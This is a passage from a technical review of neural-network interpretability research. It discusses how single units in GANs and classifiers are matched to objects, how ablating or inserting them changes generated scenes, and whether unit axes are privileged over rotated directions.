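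The term "false alarm rate" may cause some of the confusion. The methods section defines it as the share of non-butterfly photographs that fall above the threshold, which cannot exceed 9% for unit 3290. The 99% must instead be the share of photographs above the threshold that do not show butterflies.

Two figures for unit 255 in fc7 are also inconsistent. Its recall at perfect precision is 8%, the highest in the network, but Gale and colleagues report a precision of 0.97 for its top 60 photographs. Eight percent of the butterflies is about 99 photographs, so all of the top 60 should be butterflies and the precision should be 1. A precision of 0.97 implies that two of the top 60 are not butterflies, which would make the recall at perfect precision 5% at most.

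These discrepancies are small, and the main criticism still holds. In the worst case that its informedness allows, unit 3290 would give 52 false alarms for every butterfly, far too many for a usable butterfly detector. But butterflies would be 11 times as common above the threshold as in the whole collection, so the unit carries a good deal of information about them.

### How much selectivity a detector needs

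Gale and colleagues accept that the dispute is partly about words. They would reserve "object detector" for units with fairly high selectivity, but they also consider a weaker standard reasonable, which requires that at some threshold the unit is active on most images of the object and has more hits than false alarms. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator meets both conditions in the test with equal groups, where its accuracy implies that it was above the threshold for at least 56% of the pictures with large windows. It might not meet both if the kitchens were in their natural proportions.

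Bau and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, but their results suggest some answers. One is that many units share a concept, as the 31 table units in the dining-room generator do. If each contributes to some tables, the set could have high recall even though each unit has low recall. This accounts well for the misses but less well for the false alarms. If each unit is active on chairs as well as tables, the set is specific to tables only if later layers combine the units in a way that excludes chairs.

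Another answer is that locating an object and deciding whether an image contains it are different tasks. Unit 150 in VGG-16 matches aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, which converts to an F1 of 0.17. When Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998, the balanced accuracy, which gives aeroplanes and other photographs equal weight, was 85.6%. The unit is much better at recognising aeroplane photographs than at outlining aeroplanes. The reverse could be true of the bus units. Dissection selected them for their overlap with buses in one collection of images, and Gale and colleagues tested them on another, in which each photograph has a single label. A street scene labelled "traffic light" may contain a bus, and a bus unit's response to it would count as a false alarm.

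Still, rarity affects the aeroplane unit too. If its threshold correctly classifies 85.6% of photographs both with and without aeroplanes, and aeroplanes make up two of a thousand equally sized classes, only about 1% of the photographs above the threshold show aeroplanes.

Selectivity is also a matter of degree, and the number of units that pass depends heavily on the measure. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures of face selectivity to a single network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20% of single positions in the activation maps were face-selective by one measure, but at most 3% were by the other three. When they summarised each channel's whole map in one number, a different measure gave the highest share, up to 35% of channels. Equal numbers of channels chosen by each measure were still about equally useful for telling one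 face from another.

A more recent study shows that some units do pass strict tests. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in independently trained networks, meaning pairs of units, one from each of two networks, whose activations correlate better with each other than with those of any other unit. They used one such unit from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. The selection was as large as the true JavaScript portion, so the number of false alarms equaled the number of misses. The unit had an F1 of 0.98. Another unit in the same model, which was also active on JavaScript text but did not recur, had an F1 of 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection.

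A single unit can therefore have both high precision and high recall, at least for a distinctive kind of text. But the comparison with the other JavaScript unit shows that activity on the right sort of example is weak evidence that a unit is selective. Dravid and colleagues found that the recurring units become more selective in larger networks while the rest do not, so an average over a whole layer can hide two different groups. Their evidence for this in vision networks is weaker than the JavaScript test. They showed a language model the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether these shared a single visual feature, which does not measure how many other images with that feature leave the unit inactive.

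Gale and colleagues thought that generators might have more selective units than classifiers. They noted reports of impressively selective units in GANs and planned to test them with the same measures, but neither they nor anyone else seems to have published the results. The test would be fairly simple. A generator can supply any number of pictures with objects in their natural proportions, and the segmentation network can label them, though imperfectly. Researchers could then report precision and recall at every threshold for all 512 units in a layer, and for groups of units that share a name. The closest published evidence is the single test of unit 314.

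### Recent tests of unit descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether measures detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Besides IoU, only F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks. Most failures had the same cause as the butterfly paradox. Nearly all the measures detect an overly broad description when the concept is common, but many scores barely change when it is rare, because the great majority of images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit.

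The researchers treat the description as a predictor of the unit's activity, so they use "recall" for what Gale and colleagues call precision, the share of the most activating images that show the concept. Recall never fell when the researchers doubled the number of labels at random.

The accuracy figures for units 314 and 150 are also affected. They are balanced accuracies, which average the share of images with the object where the unit's activation is above the threshold and the share of images without it where the activation is below. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 64% of units. A unit can therefore score almost as high for "aeroplane" as for an arbitrary half of all aeroplanes. Informedness, the measure Gale and colleagues relied on, has the same weakness because it is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

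That IoU passed supports its use in dissection, but it does not show that 0.04 is a sensible place to draw the line.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how well names from dissection and other methods predict a unit's activity over a whole collection of images. It measured the correlation between the unit's activations on ImageNet's validation photographs and the presence of the named concept, as estimated by a network that matches images with text. Names from the 2020 version of dissection had an average correlation of 0.12 for a late layer of the classifier ResNet-50 and 0.03 for a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier. The best method that gives each unit one concept reached 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the vision transformer.

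This was a hard test for dissection, whose vocabulary comes from scenes and lacks the animal species that matter in ImageNet. The transformer units also had no activation maps to compare with outlines, so the researchers had to fill a map with a single value. But even the best single-concept names predict little of a unit's activity, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation. Describing the transformer units as weighted sums of concepts, averaging just under two concepts per unit, raised the correlation to 0.35.

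The same researchers then asked people to judge which photographs showed the concept, and ran into the base-rate problem again. The raters made errors about 13% of the time. For a concept present in one photograph in a hundred, that would give about 15 mistaken sightings for every correct one. The researchers therefore showed raters more of the photographs likely to matter, corrected for this selection in the calculation, and combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. The best method's correlation averaged 0.19 over 100 units in each network. They left out dissection because it had done too poorly in the automatic comparison.

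Not all newer methods for naming units use the measures that passed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine names, compares methods by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. AUC fails one of those checks whichever way round it is calculated. In one of the examples in *LINE*, a transformer unit scores 0.95 for "killer whale" and 1.00 for "figs". The unit may be active on both, in which case neither name alone describes it, even though both scores are high.

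A unit might score well without being meaningful. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT. People looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single coordinates of BERT's last layer. They confidently gave one coordinate three incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of sentences they saw. Random directions in the layer produced patterns about as often as the coordinates did.

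*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with automatic scores. It applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active features out of many, to trained language models and to models with random weights. Under some conditions, descriptions of the features scored about equally well for both, even though the trained models' features were visibly more abstract.

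## Switching units off and on

A unit's overlap with trees does not show that it helps to draw them, because it may have little effect on the later layers. A unit with a low overlap score may also be essential, for example if it is active on all greenery and later layers use it to draw leaves. To find out which units matter, Bau and colleagues overwrote the activations of chosen units while the generator was computing a picture, then compared the result with the picture the same random input normally produces.

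### Forcing activations to fixed values

Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, usually over their whole maps. Insertion sets them to a high value, usually at a single position, which in layer4 corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The other units keep their activations, and the later layers run as usual.

In the 2018 experiments, the value for insertion depends on the object. For doors, it is each unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws a door, with more weight on positions that the door covers more fully. With *r*ᵤ(*p*) for the activation of unit *u* at position *p*, and *m*꜀(*p*) for the share of that position's square that object *c* covers, the value is

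$$k_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,p}[\,m_c(p)\, r_u(p)\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,p}[\,m_c(p)\,]}$$

Setting all 512 units to these values at one position tends to produce the object there. The aim is to find a small set of units that has the same effect.

Bau and colleagues score a set of units *U* by its average causal effect on an object. With *x*ᵢ for the picture after insertion, *x*ₐ for the picture after ablation and *s*꜀ for the segmentation network's mask, the formula is

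$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The averages run over random inputs and positions. To compare rare objects with common ones, the authors divide the effect by the share of pixels that the object normally covers. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 50% after insertion and 10% after ablation. The effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, or 2 after dividing by 0.20. But a set of units that gives 60% after insertion and 20% after ablation has the same score, although switching it off removes no trees. The separate results for ablation and insertion are therefore more informative than the combined score.

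### Choosing twenty units

A layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight *α*ᵤ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation replaces the activation *r*ᵤ with (1 − *α*ᵤ)*r*ᵤ, and partial insertion replaces it with *α*ᵤ*k*ᵤ + (1 − *α*ᵤ)*r*ᵤ. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, and a weight of 1 overwrites it completely. The program then looks for the weights that minimise

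$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalizes large weights, with *λ* setting the strength of the penalty. The starting weights are the units' IoU scores for the object, scaled so that the highest is 1. The program adjusts them in small steps on random pictures and positions. Half of the positions already show the object. The other half do not, but would show it if all the units were set to their insertion values, so the search for door units skips positions such as open sky, where a door would not appear. At the end, the program keeps the 20 largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

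This penalty was meant to produce a minimal set of units, but it does not particularly favour small sets. If two units have the same effect, the penalty is 0.71 for a weight of 0.5 on each and 1 for a weight of 1 on just one of them. The number 20 is a convention for comparing results across objects and generators, so it does not measure how many units an object needs.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for an object, without first testing the units' effects. To insert the object, they set each unit to the threshold that only the top 1% of its activations exceed.

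### Removing trees, windows and tables

Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees in layer4 of the church generator reduced the tree area by 53.3%, averaged over 10,000 random pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, and switching off more units removed more of them. Bau and colleagues report that buildings and other objects stayed the same and that the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

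If all 512 units contributed equally to trees, removing 20 of them would reduce the tree area by about 4%. The actual reduction is more than 13 times as large, so the generator relies unusually heavily on these units to draw trees. But it can still draw some trees without them, since nearly half of the tree area remained. The experiment tested the 20 units only as a group, so some may contribute a great deal and others nothing. The authors say that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

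The segmentation network used to name the units also measured the tree area. If ablation turned some trees into blurred green patches that the network no longer recognised, those trees would count as removed. In the 2018 experiments, the search also chose the units by their effect on the network's masks. A separately trained segmentation network could check the measurements, but Bau and colleagues do not report such a check.

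Other objects vary in how easily they can be removed. For a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five objects and tested them on 1,000 random pictures. Ablating these units removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from the other four types of scene, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some pictures, a similar-looking object such as a painting replaced the window.

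The authors suggest that persistence reflects how optional the generator has learned to make each object. A conference room needs chairs, and they note that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms. But there are at least two other explanations. The limit of 20 units makes objects that depend on few units easier to remove, and tables may depend on many, as the 31 table units in layer3 of the dining-room generator suggest. The later layers might also redraw a missing table from the chairs around it. Ablating more units until the tables disappeared would test whether the limit explains their persistence, but the published comparison stops at 20.

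### Inserting doors

The effect of switching a unit on depends on its surroundings. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units in layer4 to the same values at one position at a time. On buildings, this often produced a door whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. A door that was already there could become larger. Windows and brick walls were among the places where doors appeared most readily. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced no door.

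In the 2020 version of the experiment, Bau and colleagues used the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors and tested every position in 10,000 random pictures. Again, they could easily add doors to buildings, especially on top of windows, but almost never to trees or sky. The dependence on context is therefore not a by-product of searching for units with a large effect.

To see where in the network an added door disappears, Bau and colleagues switched on door units at a sample of positions and measured the changes in every later layer. They divided each unit's change by its usual level of activity, so that very active units would not dominate the average. The changes grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. They were larger when the picture visibly changed, and the effect on layer14 was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky.

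In a shorter account of the same work, Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can block a door that does not suit its context. The measurements show that the signal has less effect in the wrong surroundings, but not how the network suppresses it, which they list as an open question. The network may not need a separate mechanism for blocking doors. Later layers may draw a door only when the door units and certain building units are active together, in which case the door units alone would not be enough.

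Inserting an object can also change distant parts of a picture. When Bau and colleagues added windows to generated kitchens by activating window units, reflections appeared on shiny tabletops. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) later reversed this relationship in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. Using 15 pairs of kitchens that differed only in whether they had bright windows, they adjusted the weights of one layer to swap bright and dim reflections. Afterwards, adding windows made the reflections weaker. Since the relationship could be reversed separately, the window units alone do not determine the reflections.

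These effects on context conflict with a stricter definition of an image's building blocks. In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) require each component of a layer's activity to affect only its own region and to add the same pattern whatever the other components are doing. They judge that the units in *GAN Dissection* meet neither condition. A door that takes on the style of its building fails the second, although Bau and colleagues count the same behaviour as evidence of learned structure. Chen and colleagues tested their own components on generators of faces, cats and ImageNet objects, but not scenes, so it remains unknown whether an image of a church can be divided into components that meet both conditions.

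### Walls behind the trees

When Bau and colleagues removed trees from church pictures, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They argue that the generator had already computed these details and that the trees had hidden them. They take this as strong evidence that the generator models the structure of the scene, including parts that are not visible in the finished picture.

However, all eleven layers after layer4 run again once the tree units are set to zero, so the picture after ablation comes from a new computation. If the activations around the missing tree represent a church wall, the later layers may continue the wall across the gap, as they would in a picture that never had a tree. The ablation would then have created the wall, which would not have been hidden in the original computation. The insertion experiments make this plausible, because they show later layers fitting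 a new door to the building around it.

We also can't tell from the training process whether the generator specifies a wall hidden behind trees. The discriminator scores only the finished picture, so there is no direct reward for doing so. But the generator might do it anyway, because it applies the same filters at every position, and the simplest solution may be to lay out a whole building in the early layers and then cover part of it using the tree units.

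The architecture limits how much of layer4 the later layers can use to draw each pixel. A 3×3 filter reaches one position to each side, which is 16 pixels in layer5 and layer6, 8 in the next two layers, and so on down to 1 pixel in layer13 and layer14. These distances add up to 62 pixels on each side, so each pixel of the picture depends on a block of at most 5×5 of layer4's 8×8 positions. If a tree covers such a block completely, the later layers cannot use the surroundings to draw the wall at its centre. They can use only the other 492 units at the tree's own positions, or draw a default. If the central wall differed from church to church and matched the building beyond the tree, layer4 would have to contain information about that wall at the positions the tree covers.

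Most trees are smaller, and for them a swap would be a better test. An experimenter could take two pictures with trees in the same place, one of a brick church (A) and one of a white wooden church (B), and set the tree units to zero in both. The experimenter would then copy the activations of the other 492 units from B into A, but only within the area of the tree. The gap in the brick church should show white wood if layer4 specifies the hidden wall, and brick if the later layers fill the gap from its surroundings. A mixture is also possible, with brick near the edges and white wood in the middle. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) manipulated groups of internal variables in several generators to find modules, so swaps of this general kind are practical, but nobody seems to have published one for the walls behind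 trees.

Another approach would be to train a small network to predict the hidden wall from the activations inside the tree's area. The prediction could not be checked for the images in *GAN Dissection*, however, because a generated church has no real wall behind its tree. Research on photographs can avoid this problem. *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild* (2023) used the true outlines of partly hidden objects to train a network to predict them from the activations of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Even a successful prediction would leave some doubt, since the added network might learn to complete the objects itself. Stable Diffusion was also trained on captions, so the result would not carry over directly to a generator trained only on churches.

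The published pictures show that the generator can produce a plausible wall when the tree units are off, but not that it had computed that wall while the tree was there.

### Removing artifacts

Some units are most active in pictures with visible faults, or artifacts. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that most activated each unit of layer4. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units whose pictures had noticeable faults. Ablating these units removed many of the faults, and the authors report that the rest of the picture stayed the same.

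They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which they also used to filter out spurious matches. It compares the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of the features that Inception, an image-recognition network, calculates for real and generated pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

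Here *r* stands for real pictures and *g* for generated ones. A lower FID means the two collections are more alike. It is 0 if their means and covariances are identical.

Ablating the 20 artifact units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. When people compared ablated pictures with the originals, they preferred the ablated ones 72.4% of the time if the artifact units had been removed, and 49.9% of the time if random units had been removed. These human judgements are useful because they involve neither the segmentation network nor Inception.

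The improvement would probably be much smaller for ordinary pictures. The test used 10,000 generated pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, and many pictures have no such faults to remove. This selection also makes the comparison with random units somewhat unfair, because random units need not be especially active in these pictures. Twenty other units with equally high activity would have been a better control. In the shorter account, Bau and colleagues report a drop from 52.87 to 32.11, with 52.27 for random units, and a preference of 79.0%. Both accounts describe the same test and neither explains why the figures differ, but the relative improvement is similar, at 37% and 39%.

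In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) repeated the approach on Progressive GANs that generate churches and bedrooms. By their criteria, 17% of the churches and 41% of the bedrooms had faults. They trained a classifier to recognise faulty pictures, used it to estimate where the faults were, and scored units by their overlap with those regions. They then tried several corrections on 1,000 faulty pictures from each generator.

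| Correction | FID, churches | FID, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 |
| Ablate random units | 53.43 | 67.46 |
| Ablate units whose top pictures have a high FID | 40.66 | 48.48 |
| Ablate units that overlap with faults | 32.82 | 44.93 |
| Scale such units down in several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 |
| Pictures without faults, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.15 |

The choice of units again mattered, but this time random ablation made the pictures worse, probably because Tousi and colleagues intervened on 20% of a layer's units in these comparisons, or about 100 out of 512, rather than 20 units. In one picture, ablating more units removed a stain from the sky but gradually spoiled the trees and the church. Most faults involved several units. One texture fault remained after the researchers ablated the automatic methods' top 20 units, but disappeared when they ablated 15 units chosen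 by hand.

The best correction reduced activations without setting them to zero. It also adjusted several layers in turn, so its success cannot be attributed to the partial reduction alone. The FID of the corrected church images was almost as low as that of images without faults, but people judged only 54.5% of the corrected images to be free of faults. FID thus somewhat overstates the quality of such repairs.

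*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* describes a case where ablation works less well. A church generator built on StyleGAN2, a later GAN design, sometimes draws text resembling stock-photo watermarks. The researchers marked the text in ten pictures, found the 60 units most correlated with it, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
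|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| Ablate 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Ablate 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Change one layer's weights in one direction | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also distorted other parts of the pictures. The alternative leaves the units on and changes the weights *W* of one layer to *W* + *Λd*ᵀ. The vector *d* specifies one pattern of activity in the layer's input, and *Λ* determines how the layer's response to that pattern changes. Inputs with no component along *d* have the same effect as before. This edit removed all the watermarks and changed little else, so the text was easier to isolate as a pattern across many units than as a list of units. But the edit still depended on ablation, because Bau and colleagues used as its target a picture from which ablation had removed a watermark.

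### Activations that the generator never produces

Layers after layer4 trained only on activations that the first four layers produced. An intervention may give them a combination that never occurs naturally, and their response may then reveal little about how the generator usually draws a picture. This can happen even when each unit has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example with two units whose natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. One natural state has the first unit at its highest value, a distance *r* from the centre, and another has the second unit at its highest value. Combining the two high values gives a state at a distance of

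$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, well outside the disc.

Inserting a door can put the network in a state that rarely occurs naturally. The 2020 procedure sets 20 units at once to levels that each unit exceeds at only 1% of positions, while the other 492 units may still describe sky. The average values used in 2018 are less extreme, but door units are still unlikely to be on naturally where all the other units are set for sky. Zeroing tree units alone may also create an unfamiliar state. Grant and colleagues point out that such departures are harmless if the later layers ignore them, but can give misleading results if they activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that features that locate objects well in diffusion models may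 cause severe artifacts when their values are forced.

Searching for units with a large effect increases the risk. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the unaltered test sentences. They then trained an intervention to change whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". When the added pathways were easy to detect in single units, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from these pathways. In unmodified versions of two of the three model families, however, Liu and Chen found almost no successful interventions that relied on single units outside their normal range, so the problem may be uncommon without planted pathways.

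The search in *GAN Dissection* has less freedom than the one in the language models, because it can choose only how far to move each unit towards a fixed value. The 2020 results on trees and doors avoid the selection problem because the units were chosen by overlap alone, but they still depend on forcing the units to particular values. Copying the tree units' activations from a similar picture without trees would be more natural, although their combination with the remaining units' activations could still be unusual.

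### Single style channels in StyleGAN2

Very small changes avoid most of these difficulties because they keep the generator close to a state it produces naturally. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) applied this idea to StyleGAN2, including a version trained on LSUN bedrooms without object labels. It studied one control at a time, whereas the experiments on trees and doors changed 20 units together.

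Their controls are style channels. Each is a single number for the whole picture, unlike the Progressive GAN units described so far, which each have a map with a separate activation for each position. StyleGAN2 calculates the number from the random input and uses it to scale the weights of a filter, which makes the variations in one map stronger or weaker everywhere. The channel contains no information about position, but changing it can still affect only the bed if the map matters mainly where the bed is.

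For each style channel, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change would affect each part of the picture, on a grid of 32×32 squares. They compared the most affected squares with every region that a segmentation network found, such as the bed or a window. For each comparison, they kept as many of the most affected squares as the region contained. With *G* for the squares they kept and *M* for the region, the score is

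$$\frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|^2}$$

Dividing by the square of the region's size makes scores comparable between large and small regions. If a channel's effects were scattered at random, the expected score would be the same for every region. A region that covers 1% of the picture and overlaps with 10% of the kept squares scores the same as one that covers 10% and overlaps with all of them, because both overlaps are ten times what would be expected by chance.

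Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 pictures and noted the highest-scoring region each time. They counted a channel as locally active if the same kind of region scored highest in most of the pictures and at least twice as often as any other kind. In the bedroom generator, 421 of 5,376 channels (7.8%) met these criteria. The most common region was the bed, which accounted for about 116 of the 421 channels (27.6%). The share of locally active channels was 15.3% in a generator of cars and 30.9% in a generator of faces. In all three generators, most of these channels were in the middle layers, as were most of the object units in the Progressive GANs.

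These figures are not comparable with the 48% of layer4 units that matched something in the living-room generator, because the style channels come from all layers and the criteria are different. The criterion for style channels sets no minimum overlap, so a channel can count as locally active on the bed even if much of its effect falls elsewhere, provided the bed usually ranks first in overlap. The bedroom analysis also used the same segmentation network as Bau and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on that network's errors.

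The results still show that a single control can mainly affect the same kind of object across many different bedrooms, which ablating 20 units could not show. When Wu and colleagues made larger changes to selected channels, they could alter one feature of a bed or a car while the rest of the picture looked the same. They also say that not every locally active channel gives a meaningful control. For faces, they judged between 4 and 10 of the 10 most localised channels in each region to be meaningful, but they give no such count for bedrooms. A channel may change only the colour or shape of a bed that other parts of the network have placed, so an effect on beds is weaker evidence than removing or inserting a bed would be.

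## Whether single units matter more than other directions in a layer

A unit that matches trees is only remarkable if an arbitrary mixture of units would not match them equally well. Suppose a layer has two units. At each position, the first has an activation *t* that is high on trees, and the second has an activation *d* that is high on doors. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

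$$u = \frac{t + d}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{d - t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Replacing *t* and *d* with *u* and *v* loses no information, since *t* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *d* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. But *u* is high on both trees and doors, and *v* is high on doors and low on trees, so neither has a single meaning. The next layer starts by forming weighted sums of its inputs, and with suitably changed weights it gets the same sums from *u* and *v* as from *t* and *d*. So it is unclear why training would align trees and doors with the activation basis, the coordinate axes that each correspond to one unit.

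Dissection considers only high activations, so it would still label *v* "door". Mixing only two units doesn't prevent it from detecting an object. But a random rotation of a 512-unit layer mixes all the old coordinates into each new one, with a typical weight of 1/√512, or about 0.04, and a single object rarely dominates.

### The rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the units' axes are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. They looked for the images *x* that maximise the product ⟨*φ*(*x*), *w*⟩, where *φ*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *w* is a direction. These images most activate a single unit when *w* is a coordinate axis, and a random mixture of units when *w* is a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared features such as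 a round upper stroke, just as the top images for a unit did. AlexNet gave a similar result on photographs.

An earlier comparison of single units with other directions relied on judging by eye a short row of the images that activated each one most. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 with dissection, which scores a direction over a whole collection of images. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, multiplied the activations at each position by a random rotation matrix, and dissected the 256 resulting mixtures. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation increased.

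The rotation doesn't affect what the network can do. If *f* computes the layer and *g* computes the rest of the network, applying the reverse rotation *Q*ᵀ before *g* gives exactly the original output. The loss of matched concepts therefore comes only from the choice of axes.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both networks, but fell more in the scene network, which started with more. Their examples also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and other directions. The top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but across the whole collection that direction overlapped with heads less than the best head unit did.

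The test shows that single units match objects much better than random mixtures of units do, but this is a low standard. It doesn't show whether a carefully chosen mixture would match trees or heads better than any single unit does.

### Removing one direction at a time

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) extended the rotation test from what units match to how switching them off affects accuracy. Switching off one bed unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. For more than half of the units in that layer, switching off the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one type of scene by over 10 points.

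When a unit is removed, the largest accuracy drop among the 365 scene types will be large partly by chance, since each type had only 200 test images. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. The worst-hit scene type lost less accuracy when they removed a random direction than when they removed a unit. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

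These results concern classifiers trained with labels. The ablations of tree and door units in the church generator had no control that used other directions. Ablating the 20 tree units removed about half of the tree area, but it is unknown how much would have been removed by ablating 20 random directions, or 20 directions chosen by their overlap with trees after a rotation.

### What the activation function allows

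A network that only multiplies by matrices has no reason to prefer any axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂. For any rotation *O*,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1) x$$

The rotated network is just as good, so each unit could stand for anything. Real networks apply an activation function *σ* to every unit separately between these multiplications. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes survive this step. A change *A* before the activation function is harmless if some change *B* after it has the same effect on every input:

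$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$$

The next layer can then cancel *B*. If *σ* leaves its input unchanged, every invertible *A* qualifies. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small constant, the only matrices that qualify are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

The case of two units, *x* and *y*, shows why. Each of these activation functions has a kink at zero, where its slope changes. Whatever *B* is, the right-hand side can have kinks only where *x* = 0 or *y* = 0. If *A* mixes the units into *ax* + *by*, the left-hand side has a kink along the sloping line *ax* + *by* = 0, so the two sides cannot be equal. So each new unit must be a multiple of one old unit. The multiple must be positive, because a negative one swaps the two sides of the kink, and no later multiplication can swap them back.

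Two retraining experiments that seem to conflict both fit this account. In the longer paper on dissection, Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's last convolutional features and retrained the layers above. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated each layer of a small classifier in turn, froze it, retrained the rest, and found that accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The difference is that Zhou and colleagues applied the rotation after the activation function, where the next layer can undo it, while Brown and colleagues applied theirs before the activation function.

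Godfrey and colleagues then ran the rotation test with and without an activation function. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fewer units matched concepts after rotation. They trained another ResNet-50 without the ReLU activation function at the end of each residual block, a group of layers whose input the network adds to their output. Rotation did not reduce the share of matched units at the ends of these blocks. The share rose in ConvNeXt, a later design that also has no activation function there. Before rotation, both networks without the activation function had far fewer matched units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

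The rise is hard to explain, because the share should stay level if no axes are special. In an appendix, Godfrey and colleagues report that the share also tended to rise inside the residual blocks of both ResNet-50s, including the ordinary one. The share may rise because they counted matched units rather than distinct concepts. If a few patterns account for most of a layer's activity, many random mixtures will follow those patterns and match the same few concepts.

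The symmetry argument shows that training can treat the units' axes differently from other directions, but not that each axis will come to represent one object. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also acts on individual units. Yet far fewer units matched concepts when Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, apparently because information was spread across units so that losing any one had little effect.

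### Whether separately trained networks agree

Networks trained from different random starting weights develop only partly similar units, even when order is ignored, which suggests that the task and the activation function do not fully determine the axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that units in classifiers of the same design, trained from different starting weights, resembled each other significantly more than they resembled rotated mixtures. But when Brown and colleagues paired off the units of two networks as well as possible, the match was far from perfect and did not improve in wider networks. At most widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

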